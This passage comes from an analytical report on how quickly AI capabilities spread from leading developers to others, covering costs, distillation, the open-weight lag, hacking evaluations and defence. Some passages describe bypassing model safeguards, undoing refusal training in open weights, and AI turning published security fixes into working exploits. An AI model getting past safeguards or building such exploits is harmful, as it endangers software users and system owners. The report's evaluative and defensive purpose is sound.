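If this is right, small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that for a training run of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, which is less than chips improved over the same period. This is somewhat reassuring about hobbyists who might train a dangerous model from scratch, but less so about well-funded followers, whose training runs are large enough to get most of the benefit.

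The finding also makes past rates a poor guide to future ones. Both leaders and followers already use Transformers and divide their compute sensibly, so any further fall in cost at a given scale has to come from other changes.

Better data may be one reason the cost falls. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public training recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. The best data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the best recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. With both together, the compute needed fell by a factor of only 1.57 a year.

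That is probably too low for large models. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per run, and some improvements in the recipes mainly keep very large training runs stable. They also left out post-training and synthetic data (training data written by AI models). However, they note that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text too.

Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project could match its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or roughly 2.5 per year, including the effect of cheaper chips. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses this example to check his sceptical view that core learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer, have improved by less than tenfold since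 2018. He guesses that hardware contributed a factor of 6, learning algorithms 5, software tuned to the hardware 2.5, and better data 8.

This is much slower than 10 times a year. But nanochat is trained on filtered web pages, not on a stronger model's answers, so it doesn't use one of the main shortcuts available to a developer who is catching up.

### Why is it cheaper to catch up than to lead?

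Developers who are catching up can learn from a model that already has the capability they want, which the first developer to reach it could not do. In distillation, they collect many of the stronger model's answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. Ho's survey describes an early example, DistilBERT, which was trained to imitate BERT and kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of the training compute.

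Estimates of the compute used to train a distilled model usually leave out the compute used to train its teacher, the stronger model it learns from. This makes distillation look like a bigger scientific advance than it is, but leaving it out is right when estimating how fast a capability spreads, because developers who are catching up don't have to train the teacher. Distillation doesn't help developers at the frontier in the same way, since they have no stronger model to learn from.

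Stronger models can also provide practice problems, worked solutions and explanations as synthetic data. This overlaps with distillation, and many people call both "distillation". Developers may not need much of this data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that developers can distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The Chinese company MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of distilling its Claude models, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from them.

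Knowing that something is possible also helps, because after one company makes a breakthrough, others can focus on an approach they know will work. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, while a speculative guess for o1 is ten times as much.

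These shortcuts have limits. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 34 percent. Distilled models also tend to do worse on other tasks than on benchmarks, especially tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Outsiders also can't distil the strongest models if developers keep them to themselves.

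The cost of the final training run also leaves out much of what a follower has to spend. MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but argues that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute is unlikely to fully make up the difference. This is compatible with a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. The company has to match leaders who keep improving, whereas someone who wants one particular dangerous capability only has to reach the level the leaders were at when that capability appeared.

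### Running costs

The price of running a model matters most to actors who use a model that others have trained. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the price per token. They then compared models of equal performance that were among the cheapest at their level. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given level of performance fell by about 5 to 10 times a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The software figure is the least certain because it is based on only 21 prices.

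Prices can fall because technology improves or because companies accept lower profits. To separate the two, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can offer to run, so competition keeps margins low. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found that prices fell by a factor of about 3 a year. They attribute this to better algorithms, in a broad sense that includes training data and distillation. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of it, because small, cheap models improve as the largest models they learn from improve.

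Earlier estimates of the fall in price were much higher. Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, and by a factor of 40 a year for GPT-4's level on PhD-level science questions. But newer models often use many more tokens to answer a question, so the fall in the price per token overstates the savings.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also estimates that the cost falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of the newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. The trend may slow, because models below some size probably can't have strong general abilities,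 however well their developers distil them.

The rate also seems to depend on the level of capability. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and by a factor of only 1.7 a year for the lowest. This and the slow fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 suggest that a capability may get cheaper fastest soon after it appears and more slowly later. If so, the number of capable actors would grow quickly at first, but a forecast that extended the early rate for ten years would be much too high.

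*The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best models on these benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. A new dangerous capability may therefore be expensive to use at first, even for someone who has a copy of the model.

### From a billion dollars to a million

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train. The table shows how long it would take until a model with the same capability costs $1 million to train, a thousandth as much, if the chosen rate stayed constant.

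| Yearly fall in compute needed (illustration) | Years to $1 million, with constant chip prices | Years to $1 million, with chips improving by 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 times | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 20 times | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The difference between a threefold and a tenfold yearly fall in cost matters much more than the difference between tenfold and twentyfold. If the cost fell threefold a year, governments and companies would have four to six years to prepare before an actor with $1 million could afford the capability, compared with less than three years if it fell tenfold. The delay would probably be longer than the table shows, because the follower also has to pay for staff and experiments, and because progress may slow as the capability ages.

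Meanwhile, the cost of training the most capable models is rising. Epoch AI estimates that it grows 3.5-fold a year. The compute used in these training runs grows fivefold a year, much faster than chips get cheaper. An earlier estimate by Cottier, Fattorini and colleagues (2024), which included staff and energy, was 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Leading companies' total spending on compute has grown at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

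The falling cost of a given capability drives its spread. Frontier training is getting more expensive, which limits how many developers can be the first to reach a new capability, but it doesn't stop older capabilities from getting cheaper. Billion-dollar training runs therefore keep only the newest capabilities in a few hands, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that dangerous AI will stay there.

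Rising frontier costs delay diffusion somewhat, because each new capability starts at a higher price. Suppose this year's frontier model costs $1 billion and frontier costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. Suppose also that the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 15 a year (a factor of 10 from needing less compute, multiplied by 1.49 from cheaper chips). This year's frontier capabilities would then cost $1 million after 2.6 years. Capabilities that first appear five years from now would start at over $500 billion and take 4.9 years to reach $1 million. If the compute needed falls by a factor of only 3 a year, the delay would be 4.6 years for this year's capabilities and 8.8 years for the later ones. These delays apply only to actors who train their own models.

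## How soon do other actors obtain what the leading developers have?

Most people who want an AI capability will never train a model that has it, so the number of actors with that capability depends mainly on how soon it becomes available by the easiest route.

### Ways to obtain a capability

Training a model independently is the hardest way to match the leading developers. A follower needs chips, skilled researchers, a lot of compute for experiments, and time. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's new methods on the day they appeared would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the rival kept improving. A follower that succeeds has a model that nobody else can monitor or switch off.

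Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, takes less compute. The follower needs access to the stronger model and a reasonably good model of its own to start from. It probably also has to build practice environments where its model can learn by trial and error, because copied answers alone don't seem to produce good reasoning across many kinds of task. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, as well as MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has also accused Moonshot of this. Developers can make distillation harder by banning suspicious accounts.

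Theft could remove the lag, since a thief might have a model before its developer released it. The thief needs a way into the developer's network, or help from an employee, and then enough chips to run the model. Estimates of the lag don't account for theft, and the public might never hear of a successful one.

Paid access requires only an account and some money. Customers can use a new capability on the day a developer starts selling it, but the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse and ban users. In the small model, paid access can make N, the number of actors, very large while the developer limits p, the chance that each one causes a catastrophe.

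After an open-weight release, users pay only to run the model, though that can be expensive. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model fills the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 data-centre chips. A small group can rent these chips by the hour or pay a hosting company that already runs the model.

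*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains why an open-weight release is irreversible. Monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls access. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. Because people keep and share copies, the developer can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

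### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025, it found that since the start of 2023, open-weight models had reached a given score an average of 3.5 months after the first closed model did, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was for a time level with the best closed model.

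By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were four months behind closed ones. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This method favors open-weight models, because one counts as level with a closed model if it comes out ahead in just 5 percent of simulated comparisons. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the estimate rises to six months.

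The size of the gap also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

The choice of tests matters even more than the rule for counting a tie. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some of them were not public. On three mathematics competitions, V4 Pro scored 96 to 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent, so these tests could show little difference between the two models. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent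 and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

Estimates of the lag can vary a lot even for a single model. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that it matches GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

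### The lag in hacking skills

The yearly risk depends more on the lag in dangerous skills than on the lag in general ability. The best evidence is on hacking, which AISI measured with two kinds of test.

One was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. The easiest suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest suited experts with at least ten years of it. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

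AISI also had models attack simulated company networks on their own. On one called "The Last Ones", a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it came out.

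AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on the results for GLM-5.2 and the short-task result for V4 Pro. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

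The simulated networks were easier targets than well-defended real ones because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The study also can't show how quickly open-weight models will match two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When AISI tested those two in April 2026, they showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

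Kimi K3 was an early sign that other actors would need more than a few months to catch up with the leading developers. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The best closed models achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code, for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

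These results are a useful check on claims from general benchmarks, because Kimi K3 was still far behind in hacking. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Kimi K3 was released ten weeks later and rivalled the best US models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats the release as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink, but it relies on those benchmarks, while Amodei's claim was specifically about hacking.

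Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. The company considered it so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to work on safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in hacking, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The underlying index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits. The jump in April may partly explain why this estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. On the same index, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

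### Is the lag shrinking?

| Evaluator and date | Skills tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
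| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The lag shows no clear trend. Between 2025 and 2026, AISI's estimates fell and Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, though Epoch AI changed its method during that time. Most results since the start of 2026 fit a lag of roughly half a year.

The research firm SemiAnalysis makes the strongest claim that the lag is shrinking. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning models and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time roughly halved with each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the first model of the agent era.

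Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which model counts as the first. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests. Their explanation of the pattern is more convincing than the halving. They suggest that a leading company pulls ahead by finding a new approach, and the others catch up once they work out how it was done. If so, the measured lag will be longest just after a breakthrough, and if it shrinks for a few months, that may only mean the next breakthrough hasn't happened yet.

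Benchmark lags probably understate how far the leaders are ahead, because they usually start from the day a closed model is released, and its developer has had it for longer. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Adding those seven months to a six-month lag would more than double it. Some of the strongest models may never be released. Developers of open-weight models also seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, which would help to explain the difference between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's of eight. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own set of benchmarks, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

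For misuse, though, the same figures can overstate the advantage of closed models. CAISI turned off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but an attacker using the public versions has to get past those safeguards. An attacker may therefore get more help from a weaker model that never refuses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks.

### From data centres to home computers

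Somebody who wants to run a model privately at home cannot use one that needs twenty data-centre chips. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

A comparison from 2026 gives a similar figure, about 11 months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scores 145 on the Capabilities Index. That is about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the index in March 2025. The Qwen model has 35 billion parameters, so a compressed version would fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. However, the confidence interval for its score runs from 141 to 151, a range that covers many months of frontier progress.

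In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) looked at over 5,000 models on the download site Hugging Face and found that the model size needed to average 35 percent on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Puri also estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on past cases. Ten older data-centre chips, available on eBay for a few thousand dollars in total, would be enough for any of them. This assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can do the work well, which Puri says nobody has fully shown.

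These campaigns are far from catastrophic, but the same trend applies to more dangerous skills. The trend also weakens any control that relies on detecting large chip purchases. Puri found that ordinary business and academic uses of AI needed more computing power than the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work.

### What a constant lag means for the yearly risk

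If the lag is constant, the public doesn't catch up with the leaders, but the models it can download improve as fast as the frontier does. If F(t) is the capability of the frontier at time t and the lag is L, the best model that anyone can download has capability F(t − L). With a lag of six months and a frontier that rises by 14 points a year, open-weight models stay 7 points behind and gain 14 points every year. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, scored higher than GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025.

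The lag determines when a dangerous capability becomes available to everyone, not whether it does. Suppose that next January a leading developer has a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. With a six-month lag, anyone can download such a model in July. With a twelve-month lag, they can download one the following January, and the hazard then rises just as it would have in July, unless defenders have used the extra six months.

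Open-weight models can already do things that only frontier models could do not long ago. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases before users received the fixes. Each exploit cost about $1,000.

The lag between the leading developers and other actors depends on companies continuing to release strong models openly, which is a business and political decision. An April 2026 Epoch AI article described companies changing their minds in both directions. Meta had argued for open models in 2024 but was now planning closed ones, with open versions to follow at some point. Alibaba was also moving towards closed releases, while Baidu had moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success with R1. If the few companies that release the best open-weight models all stopped, the lag would start to grow at once,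 although people would keep the models they already had.

### How many developers are there?

The more developers can train a strong model, the less likely they all are to keep their models closed. One way to count these developers is by the training compute of their largest known model, as the table does with estimates from Epoch AI, including its data on the lag. Some of these estimates are speculative. Many recent models have no estimate, so the counts are minimums.

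| Training compute of at least | Developers | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 | United States, China, France |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6 | United States, China, France |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1 | United States |

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba are the six developers with models estimated to have used at least 10^25 FLOP in training, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Google is almost certainly a seventh, but there are no estimates for its recent Gemini models. Only xAI has a model with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP.

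DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not in the group of six because all their models with a compute estimate are below 10^25 FLOP, yet these companies have built some of the best open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a quarter of GPT-4's compute, and scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on the Capabilities Index. A count based on a fixed compute threshold therefore misses developers who reach a dangerous capability with less compute. CAISI noted in its November 2025 test of Kimi K2 Thinking that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the open-weight frontier.

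These counts matter more for loss of control than for misuse, where a single open-weight release can outweigh them all.

### Will the leading developers keep their lead?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that "meek" models, which developers train on a small fixed budget, will eventually perform almost as well as the most expensive ones. In their view, extra compute brings such strongly diminishing returns that the leading companies' growing spending on training won't guarantee them a widening lead.

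Their argument uses a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. They assume that

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀,

where L is the loss, C is the effective training compute and L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. They set α to 0.155. Better chips and algorithms increase the effective compute of a fixed budget by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8, or about 3.9, a year. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much every year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold.

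If the leader and the meek developer each start with a $1,000 budget, the difference in their losses peaks after about 3.3 years, at 24 percent of the removable loss they started with. It falls to 10 percent after ten years and 1.4 percent after twenty. By year ten the leader is spending about 336,000 times as much as the meek developer, but neither has much removable loss left.

The evidence is mixed on whether other actors are catching up with the leading developers. The gap between the best models overall and the best at a fixed low price per token has narrowed quickly. But when Gundlach and colleagues instead compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing.

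A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in what models can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, accepts this and concludes that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures a capability. If the measure has a maximum, such as 100 percent on a benchmark, the gap always closes eventually, because both models approach that maximum. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only if performance P(C) grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow.

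Suppose a trailing developer's compute C grows over time t as a^t and the leader's as b^t, with b larger than a. If performance is proportional to log C, the performance gap is proportional to t × (log b − log a) and grows forever. If performance is proportional to log log C, the gap is proportional to log(log b / log a), which is constant over time. If performance grows more slowly than log log C, the gap shrinks to zero.

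Whether cheap models catch up with the leading ones can depend on how a skill is measured. In programming, they catch up on the share of one-hour tasks completed correctly, because that share can't exceed 100 percent. The leaders stay ahead on the length of task a programmer can hand over, which has no ceiling. Chess can also be measured both ways. Any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, though the strongest programs may keep improving against each other for a long time.

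The opposing view is that compute will continue to decide who leads. Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It adds that the leaders can copy their followers' methods too, have more compute for experiments, and can run more AI systems to speed up their own research. In April 2026, it expected the gap between US and Chinese companies to narrow little over the following two to three years, because the US limits chip exports and China would have difficulty expanding its chip production. It was less sure about the longer term, since China could catch up in chip-making.

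The two views are partly compatible, because a company can keep its lead while everyone behind it passes one danger threshold after another. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that thresholds apply to some of the worst capabilities, such as guiding a novice through the main steps of making a biological weapon. Once a model can do that reliably, a better one adds little to the danger. For these capabilities, the leaders' advantage only delays the spread. The delay could be long, since the gap can widen for years before it starts to close. Secret algorithms, or improvements that mainly help large training runs, would make the delay longer.

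Other dangers depend on having a better model than the defenders have, or on how many targets an attacker can hit and how fast. For these dangers, the biggest spenders may keep a lasting advantage. Whether that makes the world safer depends on how they use the advantage and whether they can keep control of their own systems.

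## Do defences improve as fast as access spreads?

Harm need not rise as more actors become able to cause it, because AI gets cheaper for defenders too. Software companies and public health agencies can use the same models as attackers, and they often get them earlier, which gives them time to prepare. For the yearly risk to stay flat, their defences have to lower the risk per actor as fast as the number of actors grows. Defenders are most likely to keep up in software, where copying a fix costs almost nothing, and less likely to where they need factories and stockpiles.

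### Preparing during the lag

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Toner calls the time when only a few developers have a dangerous capability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, other people can learn what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it. Some of this work uses the new models, for example to find flaws in software, but much of it doesn't involve AI. Toner's examples include training the companies that run critical infrastructure, planning how to recover from a major cyberattack, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

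Toner offers this as an alternative to keeping dangerous models away from the public forever, which she expects to fail because any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She still favours delaying open releases, which lengthens the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it, since defenders can start before the capability arrives. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

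*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. In the small model from earlier, this lowers p, the chance per actor, while N, the number of actors, stays the same. The paper treats adaptation as a complement to limits on AI development. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* is more critical of such limits, arguing that they are brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, whereas adaptation spreads defences across society.

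How much it helps to delay public access depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every year and reaches the public six months later, and defenders need two years from its appearance to neutralise it. Each capability is then dangerous for 18 months. If each adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk while it is dangerous, the total settles at an average of 1.5 percent a year. Delaying public access by twelve months instead of six would reduce this to 1 percent. Without any defence, the total would rise by a percentage point every year.

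So defences that always arrive late can still keep the hazard constant, as long as the delay doesn't grow. But if dangerous capabilities appeared twice as often, the hazard in the example would double to 3 percent a year. Toner says she doesn't like humanity's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models that are already publicly available much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

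### When does more effort on both sides favour defence?

Even without a head start, defenders may benefit more than attackers when both become more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and attacks on software. In both cases, extra investment by both sides helped the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. In a ground invasion, when both armies are small, the defender leaves gaps along the border that the invader can get through, but a large enough defending army can cover the whole border.

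A simplified version for software shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently. With effort x, each side finds any given flaw with probability 1 − exp(−x), and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it has found it and the defender hasn't, so the expected number of usable flaws is

100 × (1 − exp(−x)) × exp(−x).

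The last column of the table changes one assumption, so that each fix reaches only 90 percent of the machines that need it. Each figure in that column is the average for one machine.

| Effort by each side (illustration) | Usable flaws if every machine gets the fixes | If 90% of machines get each fix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 28 |
| 2 | 12 | 19 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 11 |

When both sides make little effort, cheaper AI makes things worse, because the attacker finds more flaws and the defender still misses most of them. Past the peak, the attacker mostly finds flaws that the defender has already fixed. A head start lets the defender avoid the peak. If the defender puts in an effort of 2 before the attacker begins, it misses only about 14 flaws, so the attacker can never use more than that.

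The result holds only if the supply of flaws is limited, so programmers must not add new ones faster than defenders remove old ones. Defenders also have to search about as hard as attackers, which a small company or a volunteer project may be unable to do. Finally, fixes have to reach users. If they reach only 90 percent of machines, the number of usable flaws never falls below about 10, and since one flaw can be enough for an attack, better searching alone doesn't make the machines safe.

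### Software: finding flaws is easier than delivering fixes

Defenders had a head start in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, sophisticated attacks on software without human help, and gave access only to trusted defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Within about five months, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has strong capabilities of the same kind. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Z.ai had given selected security partners a short head start by granting them access before it released the weights, Axios reported.

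Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations published in June, more than three times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement. This is mostly good news if the organisations fixed the flaws and users installed the fixes. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says the industry's old goal was to make attacks so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. Mozilla now thinks defenders can win outright.

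Firefox is also the best example of what can still go wrong. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before it ships the version that contains them, so attackers can study a fix while users are still exposed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) call this interval the patch gap in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. In their experiments for Epoch AI, they gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox version, some simple tools and the information public at the time. Without being told which changes were security fixes, the model identified them, then built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

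*Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the attack worked on all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. The model needed 12 to 48 hours for each, according to the Russian news item *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Each time, it also rediscovered an unpublished flaw and used it to escape the isolated process in which the browser displays web pages. Mozilla fixed that flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000, compared with about $1,000 for each Firefox attack.

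The attack therefore relied partly on slow delivery of fixes and partly on a flaw that was still unfixed. Mozilla could shrink the patch gap by publishing its fixes later or shipping them sooner, but that wouldn't protect users from flaws it hasn't found. The Chrome result suggests that a browser can be at least a hundred times more expensive to attack than Firefox.

Many organisations will find it harder than a browser maker to fix flaws before attackers use them. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched yet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies often have to test that a patch won't crash their systems, and many patches require downtime. AI cuts the time attackers need to exploit a flaw from weeks to hours, but a hospital can't necessarily restart its systems any faster.

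### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, a security release for PHP, the programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, publicly tested the whole process of finding flaws, fixing them and delivering the fixes. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws that could let a stranger run code on a web server. A developer had seen the first signs of one of them in 2024, but nobody knew of a practical way to exploit it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team, which decided by consensus, kept putting the work off. The foundation calls this a structural failure.

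The delay ended on 11 August, when AI-assisted audits led the security firm Calif and OpenAI to report the same underlying problem independently. Calif's report showed a way to take over a server. The fix came out 71 days later, on 21 October. Details of the fix had started to leak the day before, and Amazon had seen attempted attacks as early as 17 October, according to Greig (2026), *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*.

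The damage was far smaller than many had feared. By 26 October, one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempted attacks from over 600 internet addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had set up as easy targets, but there were no reports of mass exploitation.

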